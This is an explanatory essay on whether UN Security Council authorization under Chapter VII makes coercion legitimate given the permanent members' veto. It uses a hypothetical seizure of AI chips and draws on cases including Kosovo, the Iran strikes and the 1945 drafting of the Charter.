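# Does UN Security Council authorization make coercion legitimate, given the veto?

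## What does a Chapter VII authorization do, and what would make it legitimate?

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body to which the UN's member states have given primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, its 1945 founding treaty, the Council can impose sanctions on a state or approve military force against it, but any permanent member can veto such a decision by voting no. Lawyers, political scientists and philosophers disagree about whether coercion without the Council's approval is always wrong, and whether approval from a body built this way makes coercion any more right.

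Suppose a company in a middle-sized state is training an AI model near the capital, and other governments come to believe that the model would help people build biological weapons. The Security Council finds a threat to the peace and adopts a resolution that orders the host state to hand over the data centre's chips, forbids all other states to sell it more, and authorizes a coalition of willing states to seize the chips if the host refuses. Eleven members vote in favour, none votes against, and four abstain, including two permanent members. The host has no seat on the Council, so its ambassador speaks but cannot vote. Some weeks later, coalition soldiers land and take the chips.

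If the same soldiers had landed the day before the vote, their invasion would have been illegal, even though the chips were just as dangerous and the evidence was the same. What did the eleven votes in favor change?

### The rules behind the vote

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and Chapter VII allows the Security Council to authorize force. Whether there are any other exceptions is disputed.

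Members also agree in Article 24 that the Council "acts on their behalf", and in Article 25 they promise to carry out its decisions. So in law, the host state consented in a very general way to the seizure of its chips when it joined the UN.

Before the Council can coerce anyone, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Hurd (2014), in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, stresses that this determination is a political judgment, so the host need not have broken any law. The drafters deliberately left "threat to the peace" undefined, and the Council has decided case by case what it covers. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications. Article 42 covers force, which the Council can authorize without trying sanctions first if it considers that they would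 be inadequate. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, even if the host considers a data centre on its own soil a domestic matter. The Council itself decides when Chapter VII applies.

Under Article 103, if a member's Charter obligations conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement, the Charter obligations prevail.

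A Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs at least nine votes in favour out of fifteen, and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. The text of Article 27(3) suggests otherwise, since it requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", but the Council began accepting abstentions almost at once. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, trace the practice to April 1946, when the Soviet delegate abstained on a draft resolution about Spain so as not to block it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted the practice in its 1971 opinion on Namibia.

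Saying that the five permanent members approved a resolution may mean only that none of them objected strongly enough to vote no. In 1973 the Council passed resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference, with ten votes, none from the five. Four of them abstained and China did not take part. *Resolution passed by minimum number of affirmative votes* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) reports that a 2015 resolution on small arms passed with nine votes, the minimum, while China and Russia abstained.

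A permanent member's negative vote is also not always a veto. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website that accompanies Sievers and Daws's handbook, counts a negative vote as a veto only if it defeats a draft that has nine votes in favor. When the United States voted against a draft that had only eight, the draft failed because it lacked enough votes. On procedural questions, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains, nine votes carry the decision however the permanent members vote.

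Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is acting under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, or under a related paragraph on regional arrangements. Because this duty doesn't apply under Chapter VII, a permanent member can veto coercion against itself. A state that hosts the chips but has no seat on the Council can at most take part in the discussion "without vote", under Articles 31 and 32. States that supply soldiers get more say. Under Article 44, before the Council calls up troops from a UN member without a seat, it must invite that member to share in decisions about their use.

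That article belongs to a scheme that was never carried out, which is why the Council *authorizes* states to fight rather than commanding them. Under Article 43, members were to sign agreements placing particular forces at the Council's disposal. Hurd notes that nobody has ever activated this duty and that it may no longer exist. Because the Council has no forces of its own on call, it asks for volunteers, usually by authorizing willing states to take "all necessary measures". It can order sanctions, because members must obey under Articles 25 and 41, and a government can stop a shipment of chips without an army.

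### Four effects

The word "authorization" covers several legal changes that need not come together.

Most plainly, a Chapter VII authorization permits a coalition to do what Article 2(4) forbade it to do the day before. This permission can supply a legal power that exists nowhere else. In *Abd Ali Hameed Al-Waheed v Ministry of Defence* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered what entitled British forces to detain fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they were fighting armed groups and not states. Lord Sumption reasoned that the right had to come from customary international law, the Council or both. He was inclined to think that custom did not yet provide it, so he relied on the Council's resolutions.

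Permission also protects the coalition from lawful retaliation. A state may defend itself against an armed attack, but a seizure that stays within the terms of the resolution is not an unlawful attack, so the host cannot plead self-defence when it fires on the landing craft. Nor can it lawfully retaliate by, say, confiscating the coalition's assets in breach of an investment treaty, because international law allows such countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act. No Charter article states this protection explicitly, but it follows from the permission. Article 2(5) also bars members from assisting a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action, though it is not entirely clear whether the UN is "taking" the action when a coalition fights under its own generals.

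Courts have disagreed about the limits of this protection. From October 2004 British troops in Iraq held Al-Jedda, a British and Iraqi national, without charge. He claimed a breach of his right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government replied that the Council had authorized the multinational force and that, through Article 103, its resolutions took precedence over the Convention. The House of Lords accepted this argument in *R (on the application of Al-Jedda) v Secretary of State for Defence* (2007), although Article 103 concerns conflicting obligations and Britain was relying on a permission. The European Court of Human Rights rejected it in 2011. According to the International Crimes Database, the court held that the resolution had not obliged Britain to detain anyone without judicial review, that the detention was Britain's own act, and that it was unlawful.

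In the European court's view, then, a coalition can have the Council's authorization and still have to answer in court for how it acts. In a statement that the House of Lords quotes, the UN Secretariat similarly attributes the conduct of authorized operations under national command to the states that run them, not to the UN.

The same question arises in trade law, where it would bear directly on a chip embargo. World trade rules exempt action that a state takes to carry out its Charter obligations for peace and security. *UN sanctions* (2007), a post on a trade-law blog, notes that the Lords' reasoning is directly relevant to this exemption. If a permission counts as an obligation, a state could stop its exports under a resolution that merely allowed it to. The 2011 judgment supports the opposite view, though it concerned a different treaty.

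An authorization to use force permits states to send soldiers but doesn't oblige them to, so imposing a duty on third states takes a binding decision. When the Council *decides* on an embargo, Articles 25, 48 and 49 require every member it names to carry it out and to help the others do so, and a chip exporter on another continent must turn away a paying customer. Hurd illustrates how far this power can reach with resolution 1373 of September 2001, which required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze the assets of those involved. Such duties can still meet resistance. In the *Kadi* case, the European Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation that carried out a Council blacklist, because the listed man had been given no hearing and no access to judicial review.

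Finally, the Council can oblige the target to comply. If it has decided that the host must surrender the chips, the host breaches Article 25 by keeping them, even if it believes the model is harmless. A resolution that only authorized the coalition to seize the chips might not create this duty, and the host could then lawfully refuse to hand them over. The resolution in the example has all four effects because it orders the host to surrender the chips and imposes an embargo, as well as authorizing the coalition to act.

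### Legality and three kinds of legitimacy

So the vote changed the legal position of the coalition, the host and everyone who trades with the host. Whether it changed anything else depends on what "legitimate" means, and people who write about the Council use the word in at least three ways.

*Legality* is conformity with the international law in force. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief of states or publics that an institution has the right to decide. Hurd uses "legitimacy" in this sense and separates it from moral rightness, because a belief affects how governments behave whether or not it is true. *Normative legitimacy* is an institution's actually having that right, whatever anyone believes. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call it the right to rule. They say an institution has this right when it is morally justified in making rules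 and trying to secure compliance, and those under the rules have "content-independent" reasons to comply or at least not to interfere. A content-independent reason holds whether or not one thinks the particular rule is a good one, as when someone has agreed to follow a club's rules.

*Exclusive legitimacy* is a stronger right to decide, under which nobody else may act in the same domain without the institution's permission. Buchanan and Keohane think this is too strong for global institutions, though they observe that philosophers often treat something like it as part of a state's legitimacy.

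Pérez Herranz (2010), in *The Security Council and the Legitimacy of the Use of Force*, follows the political theorist David Beetham in giving legitimacy legal, normative and social dimensions. She counts force as legitimate when it serves the Charter's purposes and has the Council's authorization. That definition suits her aim of sorting the arguments diplomats made over Iraq in 2003. It is less useful here because it already includes the Council's approval, and so assumes an answer to the question of what that approval adds.

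In practice, one of these notions can apply without another. On Hurd's reading, resolutions that pass while a permanent member abstains violate the strict letter of Article 27(3), yet states accept them, and he thinks the Council would seem less legitimate if it insisted on the letter. (The Namibia opinion has arguably closed this gap between law and practice.) An institution can also be lawful without having any right to rule. A group of military dictators could validly sign a treaty creating a joint tribunal for their exiled critics, but their signatures would give the tribunal no moral authority over the exiles. Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as a sufficient test of legitimacy partly because many consenting governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. People can also keep believing that an institution has the right to rule after it has lost that right, as when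 a sanctions committee keeps the public's trust only because it has hidden that it forged its evidence.

An institution can also have a right to decide without that right being exclusive. A fire brigade has the right to order people out of a burning house, but a neighbour with a ladder doesn't need its permission to rescue them. Even where the law grants exclusivity, it may not bind morally. A postal monopoly can make it illegal to carry letters for money without making it wrong. The NATO governments that bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without a resolution continued to bring business to the Council, which suggests that they believed it had a right to decide, but not an exclusive one.

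An institution's right to decide is different from the rightness of a given decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats legitimacy as a virtue of both institutions and the decisions made within them, which makes the two easy to confuse. A court with proper jurisdiction can convict an innocent person after a fair trial. Likewise, the Council might have the right to judge the AI model and still judge it wrongly. A coalition that intervened without a vote might be correct about the danger even though it had no right to decide.

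### The two arguments

Defenders of the Council's monopoly begin with the fact that nearly every government that attacks another claims a good reason. If each could act on its own judgment, little would remain of the ban in Article 2(4). The Council is the one body to which almost all states have handed that judgment in advance, and the veto keeps it from starting a war that a great power would fight to prevent. So coercion without its approval is unlawful, and those who carry it out claim a right that nobody gave them. (*Authorising humanitarian intervention* defends a milder relative of this view on the strength of results: humanitarian wars should always have approval from the Council or from an appropriate regional body.)

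Their opponents regard the five permanent members as a self-appointed oligarchy. All five were on the winning side in 1945, nobody can vote them out, and each can veto measures against itself and its allies that it would impose on others. When the five let a resolution through, they argue, this shows only that their interests did not conflict at the time, which gives the host state no moral reason to hand over anything. On this view, the eleven votes in favor did not change whether it was right to take the chips.

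## Is Security Council authorization the only lawful basis for coercion?

In its boldest form, the legal case for the Council's monopoly runs as follows:

1. International law forbids one state to coerce another unless a recognized exception applies.
2. The only recognized exception is authorization by the Security Council.
3. So coercion without the Council's authorization is unlawful.

Security Council authorization is not the only lawful basis for coercion. The Charter's general ban in Article 2(4) covers only force, which is one kind of coercion, and Article 51 allows self-defence without a Council vote. There is wide support for the narrower claim that a state may use force against another only in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack, or with the Council's authorization. More than a hundred international lawyers stated this in an April 2026 letter, which the advocacy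 association AALEP reposted as *Letter of Over 100 International Law Experts on Iran War* (2026). White (2004) recognizes the same two exceptions in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq*. A state that claims self-defence must also justify it to the Council, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out.

### Pressure short of force

The claim that coercion is lawful only with Security Council authorization is weakest for export controls. Customary international law doesn't oblige states to trade with one another, so a government can stop its companies from selling chips abroad without anyone's permission unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty, as many have. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict export bans, but they exempt measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security interests, for instance in wartime or another emergency in international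 relations. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed, so a government can't escape the rules merely by invoking security.

The term "economic sanctions" covers measures with different legal bases. Some are unfriendly but lawful, such as cutting aid or refusing visas. Lawyers call these retorsion, and a state may adopt them for any reason. Others break an obligation to the target, as when a state freezes assets that a treaty protects. International law excuses such a breach only as a countermeasure against an earlier wrong by the target.

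The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, set out the conditions for countermeasures in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to make the target comply with its obligations, be proportionate to the injury and be reversible as far as possible. It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The state taking it must normally first call on the target to stop and offer to negotiate.

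None of these conditions involves the Council, but they limit what other governments could do about the data centre in the opening example. If the host has never promised not to train such a model, it has committed no wrong that would justify a countermeasure. Its neighbours can refuse to sell it chips, but they can't confiscate property that a treaty protects.

The Commission left open whether states that have suffered no direct injury may also take countermeasures. In practice, such states often take similar measures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, the United States and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia had not attacked any of them, and its veto ruled out a Council decision.

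Many governments object to sanctions that states impose without the Council. White comes close to their view, arguing that the power to impose economic sanctions against threats to the peace belongs to the Council because individual states never had such a police power. China and Russia jointly declared in 2016 that adding unilateral measures to the Council's sanctions can defeat the purpose of those sanctions. Critics also cite a 1970 General Assembly declaration that no state may use economic measures to make another subordinate its sovereign rights.

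The drafting history of the UN Charter counts against the view that states need Security Council authorization to impose economic sanctions. In 1945 the drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend Article 2(4), which bans the threat or use of force, to economic measures. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* also counts against it. The court held that American cuts in aid and trade did not breach the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs, although the trade embargo did breach a treaty of friendship between the two countries. Article 41 lets the Council order every state to join an embargo, but that doesn't mean a state needs the Council's permission to stop its own trade. Critics of unilateral sanctions have a better case against secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for dealing with the target, because the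 sanctioning state is trying to regulate trade between other countries.

Whether cyber sabotage counts as force depends largely on what it damages. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by altering their speed. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of the law of cyber warfare, classifies this as a use of force but reports that its experts disagreed over whether it was grave enough to be an "armed attack". An operation that only erased an AI model's files would be harder to classify. France would probably treat it as a breach of sovereignty, while Britain denies that international law has a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. Even if erasing the files were otherwise unlawful, it might be justified as a countermeasure, provided it fell short of force and the host state had broken international law first. However, permanent deletion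 is hard to reconcile with the requirement that countermeasures be reversible.

A blockade counts as force even if nobody fires a shot. Article 42 lists it among military measures, and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression (resolution 3314) includes the blockade of another state's ports or coasts. The United States and Israel began a war with Iran in February 2026, and the United States has blockaded Iran's ports since that April, with a break in the summer. According to Scripps News' *US military disables merchant ship trying to run blockade of Iranian ports*, American forces have disabled at least 15 ships since the spring, and three Indian sailors died when American forces struck a tanker in June.

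An Iranian spokesman quoted in CBS News's *Iran says it will use all means to end U.S. blockade* called both the naval blockade and the economic sanctions "military aggression" that entitled Iran to defend itself under Article 51. Sanctions alone don't trigger Article 51, however much harm they do, and The Times of Israel's *'Break the blockade'* reports that Iranian consumer prices rose 85.8 per cent in the year to November. The spokesman was right to class the blockade as force, but whether that force is unlawful depends largely on whether the United States is fighting in self-defence.

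### Consent and self-defence

A state can invite foreign troops onto its territory. Most lawyers don't count this as a further exception to Article 2(4), because force used with a state's consent isn't used against that state and so doesn't breach the article. French troops fought in Mali in 2013 at its government's request, and the host of the data centre could ask a coalition to remove the chips. Disputes arise over who may consent, as in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition fights on behalf of a government that much of the world recognizes but that doesn't control large parts of the country. Consent given under threat of force is invalid, and troops who stay after the government withdraws its consent lose their legal basis for being there.

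Self-defence needs no consent, but Article 51 requires an armed attack, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. In 1945, the United States insisted on the requirement of an armed attack. *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force* (Franck, 2001) recounts how a member of the American delegation asked what the United States could do if a hostile fleet had set out but had not yet attacked. Harold Stassen, the delegation's deputy head, replied that it could send its own fleet to be ready, but could not attack.

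Many governments now claim somewhat more than this, citing an incident from 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". He added that the response must not exceed what the necessity demanded. Lawyers who accept *anticipatory* self-defence on this basis think that a state need not wait to be attacked and may, for example, sink a fleet that is about to fire on it.

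*Preventive* self-defence goes further and would allow force against a feared attack that is not imminent. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, cited by Middle East Eye, says most international lawyers consider this untenable.

An attack on a weapon that is still being built usually counts as preventive, because its owner hasn't attacked anyone and may never decide to. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes the American position that even the capacity to destroy another state is not "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". In 2003 the United States based its case for invading Iraq on Iraq's breach of a Council ceasefire resolution, not on preventive self-defence. The restriction on preventive attacks makes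 sense because most states have, or could acquire, weapons that a neighbour fears. If capability alone justified an attack, two rivals could lawfully strike each other at the same time.

Defenders of a wider reading reply that Webster's test suits attacks by fleet better than attacks by missile. Franck calls it irrational to forbid a state to protect its survival until the threat has materialized, though he also thinks the ban on force would mean nothing if every state could judge the danger for itself. Some writers therefore ask whether waiting would forfeit the last effective chance to prevent the attack. But this "last window of opportunity" can also close when a rival finishes its air defences, even if it has no intention of attacking.

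White notes that even an advocate of anticipatory self-defence accepts that only the Council may act against threats that are not imminent. A half-trained AI model would be at most a non-imminent threat, so a coalition would most need a resolution when acting against one.

### The strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites, found that Iran had not given it the cooperation the law required. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, military sites, commanders and scientists. On 22 June American aircraft and submarines struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Earlier that year, US intelligence reports had suggested that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapon-usable material within days, but that it was at least a year from fitting a warhead to a missile and had not decided to build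 a bomb.

Israel said it faced the threat of imminent Iranian attacks and had used the last opportunity to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. It also cited Iran's 2024 missile strikes and an ongoing armed conflict. The law and policy journal Just Security observed that Israel's 17 June letter to the Council did not expressly invoke self-defence. The United States did invoke it, on Israel's behalf, so its legal case depended on whether Israel had a valid claim to self-defence.

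At an emergency Council meeting, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American strikes were lawful, and only Israel clearly supported them. But Just Security also records that France and Germany had reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence. Lawyers were also divided, though less evenly. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defended the Israeli strikes as a response to an imminent attack. The Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) denied that they were lawful self-defence, but considered whether the aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons might otherwise justify them or lessen the attackers' responsibility.

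On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time with the declared aim of destroying its missiles and navy as well as keeping it from nuclear weapons. In a letter to the Council, which McBrien (2026) describes in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*, the United States claimed individual self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, developed the claim in an April statement, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

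Rubinstein argued that both countries had been in an armed conflict with Iran for years, or at least since June 2025, and that the ceasefire had only interrupted it. In an ongoing conflict, he said, a state doesn't have to show before each new operation that another attack is imminent, or that force is still necessary and proportionate. In a footnote he also defended striking early, arguing that the last effective chance to prevent a nuclear attack by a hostile regime comes before the regime has the weapon.

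In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), a former State Department lawyer replied that the existence of an armed conflict determines when the rules on the conduct of war apply, not who had the right to use force. The capture of a single soldier can be enough to start an armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine had been in one since 2014, but nobody thinks that this made the 2022 invasion lawful. The lawyer added that Iran's 2024 barrages had followed Israeli attacks, and questioned whether force was necessary, since the Omani mediators had expected talks to continue the following week.

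Rubinstein is partly right, since it would be surprising if every lull in a war obliged both sides to justify themselves again. But this lull had lasted eight months, and President Trump had announced the "official end" of the June war when it began.

Some lawyers defend the strikes. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) does so while conceding that much of the legal academy disagrees. Allied governments were warier than in 2025. According to *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Spain and, at least initially, the United Kingdom restricted military cooperation to avoid complicity in what they considered an illegal war. In *Why US attacks on Iran violate international law*, Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi (2026), asked what would remain of the legal order if states could attack one another on their own assessments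 of future threats. The question is fair, but Iran has also attacked other states. On 11 March the Council condemned its attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan by thirteen votes to none, with two abstentions. The United States could have vetoed any similar draft about its own strikes.

### Kosovo and the case for mitigation

When NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999, its members did not claim self-defence. Kosovo was then a province of Serbia, within Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. During 1998 Serbian forces fighting a separatist guerrilla movement drove more than 200,000 civilians from their homes. That September, in resolution 1199, the Council found a threat to peace in the region and demanded a ceasefire under Chapter VII. It did not authorize force, which Russia and China made clear they would oppose. Peace talks at Rambouillet failed, and on 24 March 1999 NATO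 began bombing without a Council vote on authorization.

Two days later Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution condemning the bombing as a flagrant violation of the Charter and demanding an end to it. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted in favour. The other twelve members voted against, seven of them from outside NATO. The draft had too few votes in favour to pass even if Britain, France and the United States had not opposed it.

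The bombing lasted 78 days. Human Rights Watch estimated that it killed about 500 civilians. During the bombing, Serbian forces expelled some 850,000 Kosovo Albanians. In June, after Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw, the Council adopted resolution 1244, which authorized an international force and a UN administration for Kosovo. China abstained.

Britain had argued that international law allowed force as an exceptional measure to avert a humanitarian catastrophe. Few governments adopted this argument, and in 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing states, expressly rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. The same year, an independent commission set up by Sweden's prime minister and led by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham called NATO's war in Kosovo "illegal but legitimate". The commissioners considered it illegal because the Council had not approved it in advance, but legitimate because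 diplomatic options had been exhausted and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. Their judgment applied only to this war and gave NATO no general right to decide on others. They were uneasy about the gap between law and legitimacy, and proposed principles for closing it.

Franck's idea of mitigation explains how both halves of the verdict could be true. In *Recourse to Force* (2002), he recalled an English case in which shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy. The court upheld the law against murder by convicting them, but the Crown then commuted their death sentences to six months in prison.

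In his 2001 essay, Franck finds a similar pattern in how the UN treats illegal force. Its members said nothing when Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda, and only lightly reprimanded India for intervening in Bangladesh. But they condemned the Soviet invasion of Hungary and refused to accept Indonesia's seizure of East Timor. In Franck's view, the Council and the General Assembly act as a jury, which looks at the evidence and the circumstances and tolerates some breaches.

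But governments' silence is poor evidence of what they think the law is. They may say nothing because they approve, because they don't care, or because they need a loan from the intervening state. Some members of the jury are also judging their own actions. Franck admits that the jury isn't impartial and sometimes gets it wrong. For years the General Assembly refused to seat the Cambodian government that Vietnam had installed by force, although the invasion had removed the Khmer Rouge, who had murdered a large part of the population. Franck still sees no realistic alternative to these bodies, and wants them to have better fact-finding.

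Franck and White also disagree about what states agreed to in 1945. Franck thinks they gave up the use of force in return for a promise of collective protection, which the UN then failed to keep. White replies that the drafters knew the Council might not act, and preserved self-defence for that reason. If White is right, the Charter already provides for a deadlocked Council, and deadlock gives states no new right to use force.

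Tolerating breaches may also weaken the rule. Even a six-month prison sentence marks an act as a crime, but if breaches usually go unpunished, other governments may conclude that they are allowed. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he recalled that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Council's approval. He would very probably have invaded anyway, so the speech shows only that he could use the Kosovo intervention in his public justification.

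The contrast between Osirak and Iran is more troubling. In 1981 the United States voted to condemn Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 2025 it bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, while close allies spoke of Israel's right to self-defence. But in 2026 its lawyers based their case on an existing conflict rather than openly claiming a right of prevention, which suggests they still thought the rule against preventive force would weaken their case.

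Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General during the Kosovo war, asked those who insist on a Council mandate whether a coalition ready to stop the 1994 genocide in Rwanda should have stood by because the Council had not acted in time. He asked those who welcomed the Kosovo war who could invoke it as a precedent, and in what circumstances. The mitigation argument answers the first question well, since hardly anyone would want to punish the rescuers. It is less helpful with the second, because the intervening states learn how others judge the intervention only after they have started bombing.

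### Can the Council itself break the law?

Coercion can be unlawful even with the Council's approval, if the Council exceeds its powers. Article 24(2) requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. The Council is also bound by peremptory norms, the few rules that states can't override even by treaty, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. The International Law Commission concluded in 2022 that an international organization's decision creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm. The ban on aggression is also peremptory, but the usual view is that force within a valid Council authorization isn't aggression.

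In 1995 Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial before the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The appeals judges held that they could review this question and that the Charter does not place the Council above the law. They then found that Article 41, which covers measures short of force, allowed the Council to create a court. This result was predictable, since the judges were ruling on the existence of their own tribunal, but they could have reached it without accepting that the Council has legal limits.

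White thinks the Council overstepped those limits in July 2002 with resolution 1422, which gave peacekeepers from states outside the International Criminal Court a renewable twelve-month immunity from that court. The Council cited Chapter VII but did not explicitly find any threat to the peace, and White thinks treating the immunity as an Article 41 measure stretches the article "beyond breaking point".

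No court has a general power to annul such a resolution. In 1992 the Council imposed sanctions on Libya to make it surrender two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 treaty entitled it to try them itself. The International Court of Justice refused to order interim protection, and the case ended years later without a ruling on whether the sanctions were lawful.

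The *Kadi* litigation in the EU got further, but indirectly. In 2005 a lower EU court would test the Council's blacklist only against peremptory norms, and it found no violation. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's regulation under the EU's own standards, but declined to rule on the Council's resolution. EU members therefore still had a duty to the UN to freeze Kadi's money, but could not rely on that regulation to do it. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson's office to examine requests for removal from the list.

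The legal effect of an unlawful authorization depends on the defect. If the Council approved torture, its resolution would give no legal protection, and soldiers who relied on it could be prosecuted. If the Council found a threat to the peace on thin evidence, its resolution would be much harder to challenge, because the Charter leaves that finding to the Council and courts presume that UN organs act within their powers. Governments might then have to decide for themselves whether to obey. In 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop complying with the sanctions on Libya unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in a neutral country. The two governments accepted such a trial that August. A state under embargo can hope for similar support, but it would come too late for a host state whose chips a coalition had already seized.

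## Were the five permanent members self-appointed?

Article 23 of the Charter lists the five permanent members by name, and no electorate has ever voted on them. Whether they appointed themselves depends on how their names got into the text and on what the other states agreed to when they signed it.

### From the League of Nations to Yalta

The UN veto replaced a broader one in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the world wars, where almost every decision needed the agreement of every state at the meeting. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts as many as fifteen vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. Japan used its vote to block a resolution condemning its invasion of Manchuria. The governments that planned the UN wanted fewer vetoes, but the great powers among them intended to keep their own.

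James finds that the leaders of all four great powers wanted a veto, contrary to the popular account in which Stalin forced it on reluctant Americans. An American plan of December 1943 already included unanimity among the permanent members as one option for deciding on the use of force, and President Truman later wrote that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate. The four powers disagreed over whether a great power could veto action in its own dispute. The United States, Britain and China thought that any party to a dispute should abstain. The Soviet Union refused because it expected to have no friends on the new Council, having been expelled from the League for attacking Finland.

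In the autumn of 1944 the four governments drafted a plan for the UN at Dumbarton Oaks, but they had to leave the voting rule open. By January 1945 Roosevelt was moving toward the Soviet view. He worried that the United States would have no vote in a dispute with Mexico. A month later he, Churchill and Stalin settled the matter at Yalta, without China or France. Their "Yalta formula" became the rule in Article 27(3), under which a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but may vote on sanctions or force.

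The number of permanent members was also negotiable. Stalin would have preferred two, and Roosevelt for a while considered adding Brazil. The United States pressed for China as a counterweight in Asia, and Britain wanted France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe. France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, then accepted one after American overtures. One of its diplomats pointed out that a veto could be useful for "preventing the Council from meddling unduly in affairs which are our own". James thinks that only the American, British and Soviet vetoes were indispensable to having a UN.

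### The San Francisco conference

In April 1945 delegates began meeting in San Francisco to turn the draft into a treaty. Fifty states eventually took part. Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition to the voting formula. He and his colleague Frank Forde reported the argument to Canberra in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945).

Evatt was willing to accept a veto over sanctions and force. "We don't mind a veto in a shooting-match," he said, because the big powers would have to do the shooting. He saw no good argument for a veto over peaceful settlement. Under the formula, a great power that was not involved in a dispute could stop the Council from helping to resolve it, even if the other ten members and both parties wanted help. He also objected that each great power could block enforcement by regional organizations, and that each could block any amendment to the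 Charter, which gave them all a "right of veto in perpetuity".

Fourteen other delegations supported him on peaceful settlement. Only the four sponsoring powers and five other states opposed him. South Africa said it would vote for the formula to keep the great powers united, not because it thought the formula was good.

Evatt, the leading critic of the veto in 1945, was willing to accept it for Chapter VII authorizations of force, the decisions this debate is about. Of his objections, only the one to the amendment rule still applies to those decisions.

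On 22 May the smaller states sent the sponsors more than twenty questions about what the formula meant. These exposed a split among the sponsors, as the Soviet delegation held that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute and the Americans disagreed. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised the issue in Moscow with Stalin, who called it insignificant and accepted the American position.

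On 7 June the sponsors agreed on a joint statement, which France endorsed. In it they confirmed that no permanent member could veto discussion, but said that the veto would apply to any disputed decision about whether a question was procedural. A permanent member could therefore veto a decision to treat a matter as procedural and then veto the matter itself, a manoeuvre known as the double veto.

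The statement defended the formula on two grounds. First, decisions would need seven of eleven votes, so the five could not act without at least two elected members. Second, the formula gave the great powers no new right, because the permanent members of the League's Council had always had a veto. That is true, but every other state on the League's Council had also had one, and the Charter took it away from the non-permanent members.

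The next morning the American delegation planned how to get the formula adopted. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945), Senator Tom Connally intended to tell the small powers that the United States considered the wording essential to its joining. Secretary of State Edward Stettinius thought it was time for the country "to throw its weight around". By his own account, Connally told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report, "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up his copy and threw the pieces on the table.

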